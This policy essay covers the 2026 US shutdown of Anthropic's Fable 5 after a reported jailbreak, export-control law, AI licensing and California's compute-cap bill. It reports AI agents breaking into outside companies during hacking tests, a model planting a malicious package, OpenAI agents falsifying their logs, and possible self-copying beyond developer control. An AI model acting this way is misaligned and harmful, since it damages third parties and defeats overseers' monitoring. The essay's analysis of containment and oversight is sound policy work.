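Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Within three days, Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to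 Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and risked civil and criminal penalties for not complying, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

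Lutnick's letter cited a risk that the models would serve foreign military intelligence, and didn't mention hacking. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a fuller explanation in public, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

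Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, that the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but according to the R Street Institute, a security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings also thought they showed questions that defenders would normally ask. The government's case is harder to assess because its evidence is still secret.

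On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Fable stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). His third letter, on June 30, ended the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable returned the next day.

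By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

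### How an "is informed" letter works

American export rules mostly work from published lists of goods, destinations and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can act without changing those lists by sending an "is informed" letter. In it, BIS privately tells one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect immediately. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that BIS sent such a letter to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that these letters often come before a public rule.

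Congress exempted export controls from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on that exemption in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The same provision exempts them from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agency decisions, so a company that wants to challenge a letter mostly has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Checks inside the government are also light. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). He said the June decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

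A fast, secret procedure makes sense when officials want to stop a shipment of chips to a suspicious buyer. In June, Lutnick used the same procedure on a service that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both apply only to exports and similar transfers, and it is unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as such a transfer.

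When someone in Canada sends Fable a question, the weights normally stay on a server in the United States and only the answer crosses the border. If a foreign national sends the question from Chicago, nothing crosses the border, so the government has to use the *deemed export* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

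Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chatbot user receives the technology, because the user never sees the weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought BIS lacked this power.

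The government could reply that access gradually transfers the technology, because a foreign laboratory can distil a model by collecting its answers. But the export rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Another argument is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, though it would support controls on dangerous answers much better than a ban on every question a foreigner might ask.

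The government's authority is therefore strongest over the weights and weakest over ordinary use by people from countries that the military intelligence rule doesn't list. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. No court appears to have ruled on the export question, and judges had less reason to do so after the controls ended a week after the suit.

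In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced chips by companies from China and some other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attaches the licence to the export or transfer of the chips, so BIS did not have to decide whether remote use is an export. The rule also removed the export classification for model weights (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The government had never enforced that classification. The rule left BIS's power to send letters in place.

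### Whether the United States now licenses models

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the June events created a licensing system in all but name. A licensing authority decides what standards a product must meet, who can have it early and when it can go on sale. In his view, the administration now does all of this through the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409, its lists of trusted partners and the threat of another letter.

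His best evidence is OpenAI's behaviour. On June 26, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive called "bad news". On July 8 the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. S&P Global reported that Kessler later told Congress BIS had "tools at our disposal" against developers that ignored the order's voluntary path. People on the right have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

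There are good arguments against this description. The executive order disclaims any mandatory licence, and a Just Security commentary on the order argued that courts would immediately block a licence with no plausible basis in statute. The government has forced only one company to withdraw a model, and it did so after the release and relented within three weeks. OpenAI could also have refused the request.

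The United States doesn't formally license models, because no rule requires an authority to approve them before release. But a court can block an unlawful licensing system only if someone sues, and in June neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did. A company negotiating with officials to get its best product back has good reason not to antagonise them. Officials therefore have much of a licensing authority's influence without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that normally come with a licence. In October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote that even the range of models it covers was unclear.

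### Four ways to write the power into law

Rasser wants Congress to replace this arrangement with a statutory review agency built on CAISI. He points out that creating a competent evaluator is a separate task from creating the legal authority to act on its findings. Without that authority, the government has to use export law even when it has an evaluator. If it has the authority but no evaluator, its orders rest on whatever a rival company reports.

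A legislature could give such an agency power at four points in a model's lifecycle. The table shows a workable version of that power at each point, using Rasser's deadlines for release reviews and emergencies.

| Power | Who decides | Evidence | How fast | How a company appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | The agency | Planned compute, security for the weights, tests of the developer's earlier models | Months, while the developer plans the run | Written reasons for a refusal, then a court |
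| Licence before release | The agency, using accredited evaluators | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards | 30 days | As above, and the company may release the model if the agency misses the deadline |
| Corrective order | The agency | A specific defect and the company's response to it | Days or weeks | A court can suspend the order before it takes effect |
| Emergency halt | The head of the agency | A credible claim of acute danger, checked against earlier tests | 72 hours | A court hearing within days, and the order lapses unless the agency confirms it in writing |

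Requiring a licence before training is the only one of these powers that can prevent a dangerous model from being built. But officials would have no model to test, so they would have to judge the developer and its plans. They would therefore find it hard to justify a refusal, which the developer could easily challenge.

Requiring a licence before release lets officials test the actual product. Sanders's and Schiff's bills both take this approach. Rasser expects a 30-day review to cause little delay, because it would run largely alongside the tests developers already do. But such a review wouldn't have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch, and Amazon still found a new technique within days.

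Regulators therefore also need a way to correct models already on sale, which the European Commission has. Rasser proposes graded remedies. A narrow jailbreak would require a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to misuse, the company might have to limit who can use it and keep better logs. An acute threat would warrant a full emergency order. On this scale, Amazon's finding would probably have called for a patch, which is how the dispute ended.

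### When an emergency halt is worth its cost

An official who receives an alarming report has to decide whether to stop the model while experts check it. In simplified form, a halt is worthwhile if:

pH > C

Here p is the probability that the report is correct, H is the harm the halt would prevent if so, and C is the cost of the halt. H includes only harm that an attacker couldn't cause just as easily with another model. Sacks and Anthropic disagreed mainly about H. If Haiku 4.5 could do everything that Amazon got Fable to do, H was close to zero even though the jailbreak was real.

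The shutdown did a lot of harm. Legion told the court that losing Fable was eroding its viability as a business. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computers against attack. An order restricted to a few high-risk uses would have done much less harm, but Anthropic couldn't even separate foreign users from American ones. A law could require developers to build and test controls for partial restrictions like these before an emergency.

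Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale would give officials better grounds for a decision than they appear to have had in June. A public agency should control the final version, because a company that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an incentive to call them minor.

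### What a fair stop order requires

Six days after the shutdown, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concerns, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, what would make it lift the restriction, and who would decide. A statute could turn most of these questions into duties for the agency.

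In an emergency, officials can't fulfill all of those duties before they act, and American courts accept this. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize spoiled poultry from a cold store without a prior hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. For AI, the later hearing must come quickly, because a model cleared after a year will be obsolete. If officials have evidence they can't publish, they can show it to a judge and to company lawyers with security clearances, and give the public an unclassified summary.

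Rasser would place the burden of proof on the government and let an order lapse if officials missed a deadline. Under his timetable, a report received on June 12 would have led to a temporary order by June 15 and a written determination by about July 15. A restriction could therefore have lasted longer than the real one, but Anthropic would have received a narrower order, independent validation and reasons it could contest.

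### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared a possible security review of AI models to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the June order rejected an "FDA for AI" but created a benchmark that such an agency would need.

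Several features of drug regulation would work for AI. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof, and a drug goes to small groups of patients before it goes on sale. The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if it poses an imminent hazard, and the company then gets an expedited hearing. Clinical trials are much harder to copy. A trial can estimate how often a drug damages the liver because no one is trying to make the drug fail, whereas attackers look for ways around a model's safeguards. Their victims may also be people who never used the model.

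Aviation offers a better precedent for stopping a product already in use. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and let it fly again 20 months later with specified changes. An AI regulator could similarly target one model and state what the company must fix. But investigators could trace the crashes to a particular flight control system and test the repair, whereas a new filter that stops a known jailbreak doesn't show that no others exist. The 737 MAX also shows the danger of relying on the manufacturer, because the regulator had let Boeing employees do part of the certification.

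Nuclear power is the closest comparison for a licence before training, because an operator needs permission before it builds a reactor. There are few operators and their sites are easy to find, as with the largest AI data centres. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for the abilities a model will have after training. A model is also harder to keep in one place than a reactor, because a thief can copy its weights.

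### Objections to giving anyone this power

The June dispute makes fears of political misuse hard to dismiss. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company asked for restrictions on the use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later publicly celebrated the export controls. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". Conner imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that officials could demand changes to a model's political answers and prefers the voluntary tests that CAISI already runs.

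These dangers exist even without a statute. Rasser argues that fixed terms for the agency's leaders and mandatory written findings would make abuse harder than it is now, when a chief executive can prompt a shutdown by contacting a cabinet secretary. He is probably right, but courts may not catch every abuse. A divided appeals panel let the Pentagon keep excluding Anthropic's models, and the company has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Conner would therefore also let Congress override a restriction.

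Licensing can entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers and already know the officials. A high spending threshold would exempt most small developers but not the next serious challenger to the leaders, which would have to pass its first review with less experience than they have. Fixed deadlines and public criteria would help that challenger more than they would help OpenAI or Google. Funding the agency from taxes instead of industry fees, as Rasser suggests, would also help the challenger more.

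The free speech objection is harder to assess because courts haven't decided whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless. These might resemble the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965, when it ruled that a state could require approval before a film's release only if the censor had to justify a ban and a court could review it promptly. An AI licence would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge if it depended on whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, and never on political opinions.

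Finally, the regulator might not understand the models it regulates. CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, according to Rasser, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year. CAISI has still completed more than 40 evaluations, so it could probably check a single claim within 72 hours if it had tested the model before. Reviewing every frontier release in 30 days would take far more people, and Congress should fund those staff before it makes approval compulsory.

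### Weights already public, and what AGI would add

A halt works on a model like Fable because every user depends on the company's servers. It does not affect published weights, and Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain their spread. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable's exploit demonstration, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for publishing its weights, so no order to Anthropic could take that ability away from attackers.

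Governments can still act elsewhere. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls work only at the right chokepoints. The November rule on remote access to chips is one attempt at this, and it can make it harder for companies in the targeted countries to run a downloaded model at scale. In the United States, a ban on publishing dangerous weights would face legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, writes that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

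AGI would make shutting down a model riskier. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on one system for much of their skilled work, switching it off could itself cause a disaster, and officials would hesitate even with good evidence for doing so. Regulators would need to require backup systems and rehearsed, gradual shutdowns well before institutions became that dependent.

A stop order also depends on the developer being able to carry it out. A system more capable than the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face might copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, and ordering the developer to stop it would then do little.

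The possible harm would also be much larger. When H is very large, even a small p justifies a halt under the formula above, so almost any alarming report could be enough to shut down a competitor. Lowering the standard of proof for AGI would therefore make independent checks more important. If a mistake might be irreversible, the safest time to refuse permission is before the training run, when officials know least about what the model will be able to do.

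## Rules for AI used and tested inside the company

A company can use a model as soon as it has trained it, and its staff may have the model writing code and running experiments for weeks or months before customers can use it. Many of the rules described so far do not cover this *internal deployment* because they apply only once a company offers a model to other people. China exempts it, lawyers dispute how much of it the EU AI Act covers, and a licence required for release would come too late to affect it.

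An AI agent used inside a company can harm outsiders before its release, because it may have an internet connection, passwords and permission to run programs. For most products, rules that apply only once the product leaves the factory are good enough, since a car that stays in the factory can't hit a pedestrian. An AI agent can also help build its successor, so a regulator who waits for each release may find that the company is already several versions ahead of the last model outsiders tested.

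The American state laws cover more of what happens inside the company. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Large developers must therefore send California summaries of the risks from internal use. They don't have to limit that use unless their own frameworks commit them to doing so.

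### The break-ins of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, three other developers admitted to similar break-ins. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer, told Newsweek that the scale and sophistication of the Hugging Face attack were shocking "even by AI safety-research standards".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). He also accuses OpenAI of disclosing the episode and related incidents too late (Focal News, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills*, 2026).

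Anthropic disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. British government testers separately reported another case.

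In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during testing. In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Four leading developers had the same kind of accident within a few months, so one careless team can't explain them all. Developers may have run many more hacking tests than before, in which case even a low failure rate would produce several break-ins. Whatever the cause, a law that requires companies to test for hacking ability creates a hazard unless it also covers how they run the tests.

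### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's research organisation was by then using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

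In November, a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), looked at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that agents completed 46% of those they were given in October without help, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached as much as $23,000 a day.

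None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A researcher who has five agents try five versions of an idea and keeps one has used a lot of machine time for one result.

The 46% is also hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and probably choose ones they expect an agent to manage. As agents improve, researchers will give them harder work, so the rate could stall even while the agents are still getting better. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures and says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

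### Whether progress could suddenly accelerate

If agents also took over those decisions, this would be recursive self-improvement, with each generation of AI developing a better one. Whether this would cause a sudden acceleration depends largely on whether each round takes less time than the last.

Suppose the first new generation of models takes D months to build, and each later generation takes k times as long as its predecessor. If k is less than 1, even an endless series of generations would take only:

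D/(1 − k)

With D = 12 and k = 0.5, the total is 24 months. No real process could continue this way forever, because chips and electricity would run short. But the first five generations would take just over 23 months, and the fifth would take about three weeks, less time than most legislatures need to schedule a hearing. If k is 1, generations arrive at a steady pace, and if k is greater than 1, they arrive more and more slowly.

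The case for a k below 1 is that digital researchers have advantages over human ones. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent day and night and apply an improvement in one to all of them at once, whereas a human researcher takes years to train. OpenAI's success rate also doubled between March and October, which suggests that agents are improving quickly at the relevant work.

The case against a large speedup is that research has bottlenecks besides human work. Large experiments need a lot of compute, and adding agents doesn't by itself add chips. If human work takes up 60% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up 40%, agents that did all the human work instantly would make the project 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. To speed it up further, they would have to reduce the time experiments take, for example by choosing more informative ones or finding ways to run them on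 smaller models. New ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Agents probably already speed up research, but the published figures aren't enough to determine k. That would take evidence from a system that does all of the research, including choosing what to work on, and no company has reported having one.

Some people involved in the Californian bills expect such a system soon. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsors two of the bills, told his followers that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he was very uncertain. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives median forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" that all fall in 2027, the earliest in May. These forecasts come from people who study the question closely but also want legislators to act quickly.

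The companies have also expressed concern. On the day of OpenAI's September report, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, which looks hypocritical but also shows why a voluntary slowdown is difficult. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals and may not make the world any safer, so even managers who would prefer a slower race have a reason not to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point when he endorsed SB 27, telling White that companies "are not willing to risk falling behind". Unlike a voluntary slowdown by one company, a binding rule could slow all of them together.

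### Reports, containment and the security of weights

The least intrusive rule would require companies to report how they use AI internally. OpenAI publishes its figures voluntarily and could stop. Its rivals may define a "task" differently, which would make comparison difficult. SB 27 would require monthly public reports on the capabilities of a company's frontier models and on how it divides its compute between research, customers and reducing risk. The reports would also include surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work.

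The surveys deserve less weight than the compute figures. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools are far better now, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

A *containment duty* would require a company to keep a model under test away from other people's systems. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add such language to the FRONTIER Act because of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). One of the Californian proposals would go further and make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (Focal News, 2026).

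The 2026 incidents suggest that a containment duty should require a company to confirm before each test that the environment has no route to the internet. That check should have caught Anthropic's mistake. The company would also need monitoring and logs that the model can't alter, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. Someone on duty would need the authority to stop the test, and the company would have to tell any outside victim promptly.

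American law already imposes similar duties on laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, which must register with the government and meet containment and security rules. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a pathogen, could plan its escape, and because an AI company needs to connect some agents to the internet to learn how they behave there. Sensible rules would therefore be stricter for more capable models and riskier tests. A hacking test, for example, would require much stronger isolation than a test of whether an agent can book a flight.

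Security standards for model weights protect against theft, and to some extent against a model copying itself to an outside computer. The EU AI Act requires adequate protection without specifying a level, and the state laws require companies to describe their own protections. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels that a law could use, the lowest designed to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand the most capable nations.

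Theft of model weights matters more once models do research, because a thief who copied an automated researcher would gain both the current model and the ability to make further progress. But the strictest security limits who can work with the weights and on which machines, which slows research, including safety research. A developer that adopted such security alone would slow its own research but not its rivals', so a common legal standard would help here too.

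### SB 27 and its limit on research compute

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of research directly. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026, with Bonta's support. Becker told Focal News that he fears explosive growth in capabilities that would "blow through our ability to control it".

The most detailed account of the bill comes from Lifland and colleagues, who support it and have advised the Secure AI Project on it. The main limits would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Such a developer could use no more than a fixed percentage of its compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also have to wait a fixed period before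 using a new model for that research.

Both limits would begin on April 1, 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. A California law normally takes effect on January 1 of the year after it passes, so an April start would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to treat the bill as urgent.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five laboratories and that the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. According to the article, from July 2027 the office could also limit progress in other ways and require a minimum share of compute for safety if it found that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems.

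Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of compute a month, and its total compute doubles every year. Suppose also that the state caps research at 40% of that compute and requires at least 10% to be used for reducing risk.

| Use of compute | Before the law | With the limits | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier research | 600 | 400 | 800 |
| Reducing risk | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Serving customers | 350 | 500 | 1,000 |
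| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Research compute falls by a third at first, but after a year it is higher than it was before the law. The cap delays its growth without stopping it. If total compute doubles every year, cutting the research share from a to s delays research compute by:

log₂(a/s) years

The delay here is log₂(1.5) years, or about seven months. A 30% cap would make it one year. To hold research compute at 400 units, the state would have to halve the cap every year, so the power to adjust the cap may matter more than its initial level.

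A proportional cap also gives companies a reason to use more compute outside research. At 40%, every three extra units used outside research allow two more units of research. A developer could increase its non-research use by cutting prices and serving more customers, which would benefit them, or by running pointless work that counts as service. A laboratory with hardly any customers would have to cut its research compute much more than an established company would.

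### The delay before a new model may do research

During the waiting period, a company could train and evaluate the new model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research or use the model's output to materially improve its training methods. The period would restart whenever the company changed the weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recently wrote about a similar "waiting period".

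This limit would have the greatest effect after AI had taken over most of the research. Suppose a new generation takes six months to develop, the wait is three months, and only the newest model speeds up the next round. Each cycle then takes nine months. If automation cut development to one month, the cycle would fall to four months. Automation would therefore make progress 2.25 times as fast with the wait, compared with six times as fast without it. The wait sets a minimum length for each cycle, however good the models become, and gives outsiders time to examine a model before it helps build the next one.

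The bill has a serious gap, however. Lifland and colleagues explain that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, a company could soon do its research with models below that threshold and avoid the wait. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for these models.

They also worry about outsourcing, since a start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research with no delay, and the results might get back to the developer. Enforcement would be weak at first, because independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit in the meantime. Until then, SB 27 would largely fail the third test for a binding rule, that someone outside the company can find out whether it complied. The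 penalties could eventually be large. For each day of a violation, a company could owe $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too.

SB 11 is a blunter proposal, which Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the pause on self-improving AI would be temporary, and Focal News names Senator Jerry McNerney as the legislator behind it. A moratorium avoids arguments over percentages, but it needs a precise definition of what companies must stop doing. AI already writes much of the code at leading laboratories, so a broad definition could halt ordinary programming, while a narrow one could let a company continue as long as an employee approved each step. Legislators would also have to decide what would end the pause. A fixed date is simple,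 but the safety problems might still be unsolved by then.

### Relocation, measurement and lost safety research

Opponents can argue that developers would move their research out of California, though moving might not free them from the limits. SB 53 already applies to developers elsewhere if Californians can use their models, but it mostly requires documents, and limiting experiments in a Texas data centre would be a bolder use of state power. A 2023 Supreme Court decision helps California because it let the state set conditions on how farmers elsewhere raise pigs for pork sold in California. A court could treat SB 27 as a similar condition on selling AI models, or as an attempt to regulate another state's industry.

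Congress could also settle the matter. The Great American AI Act, as drafted in June, would displace SB 27 because that bill regulates model development. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably displace the monthly reports but might leave the compute cap alone, since limits on research aren't among the three subjects it pre-empts.

Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer. The best downloadable Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones, so American companies could lose much of their lead if the delay were long enough. Supporters can reply that Chinese developers would slow down somewhat too, because they learn partly from American models. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill would gain about a year, on an optimistic view, and want governments to use that time to negotiate wider limits. The case for a strict state cap would be much weaker if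 other countries didn't agree to any limits.

Measuring research compute is difficult even for an honest company. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Some chips do more useful work per operation than others, so a developer could lower its reported research share by choosing which chips to assign to research. A single training run can also serve several purposes, such as improving a model's chemistry skills and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Mowshowitz, who used to be sceptical of such strict bills, now endorses SB 27, but he notes that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon has doubts about proportional caps while supporting other parts of the bill.

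The state could reduce these problems by prescribing one method. For example, it might weight each hour of computing by the chip's market rent, which would reflect differences in quality better than counting operations. Disputes over categories would remain, as they do in taxation, where companies also have an incentive to misclassify spending. Tax authorities manage this with detailed rules, audits and penalties, all of which SB 27 would need much earlier than October 2028.

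The remaining objection is that slowing AI research could also slow safety research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, helping to solve alignment and defend critical infrastructure. Some safety discoveries also come from experiments that make models more capable, so a cap that reduced those experiments could delay progress on both safety and capability.

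SB 27 partly addresses this by letting companies use a new model for safety and security during the waiting period, and by allowing the state to reserve compute for reducing risk. In the example above, compute for reducing risk doubles while research compute falls. Whether safety work also doubles depends on whether the company has enough good projects and people to supervise them, and on who decides what counts as safety. A company could describe training its model to follow instructions more reliably as reducing risk, although this would also make the model a better researcher. Newsweek reports that Microsoft wants graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, which could ease this conflict by applying the strictest limits only when AI systems begin to direct the research themselves. A regulator would then need prompt evidence from inside the company that this had happened.

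## Lawsuits, general law and insurance

Someone harmed by a chatbot can sue now under laws much older than generative AI, while legislators may take years to agree on rules for AI research. Courts and regulators have applied these older laws to AI companies since at least 2023. They work fairly well when an identifiable person suffers a limited loss, but are much weaker against the catastrophes that the frontier bills are meant to prevent.

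### Older laws that cover generative AI

The largest known payment over how a company built its AI models came from a copyright case. Training a model involves copying the training material, and American developers argue that this is *fair use*, a kind of copying that needs no permission. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Another judge in the same court wrote the same week that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, so the question remained open. Anthropic then settled the authors' class action against it for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The company's insurance didn't cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

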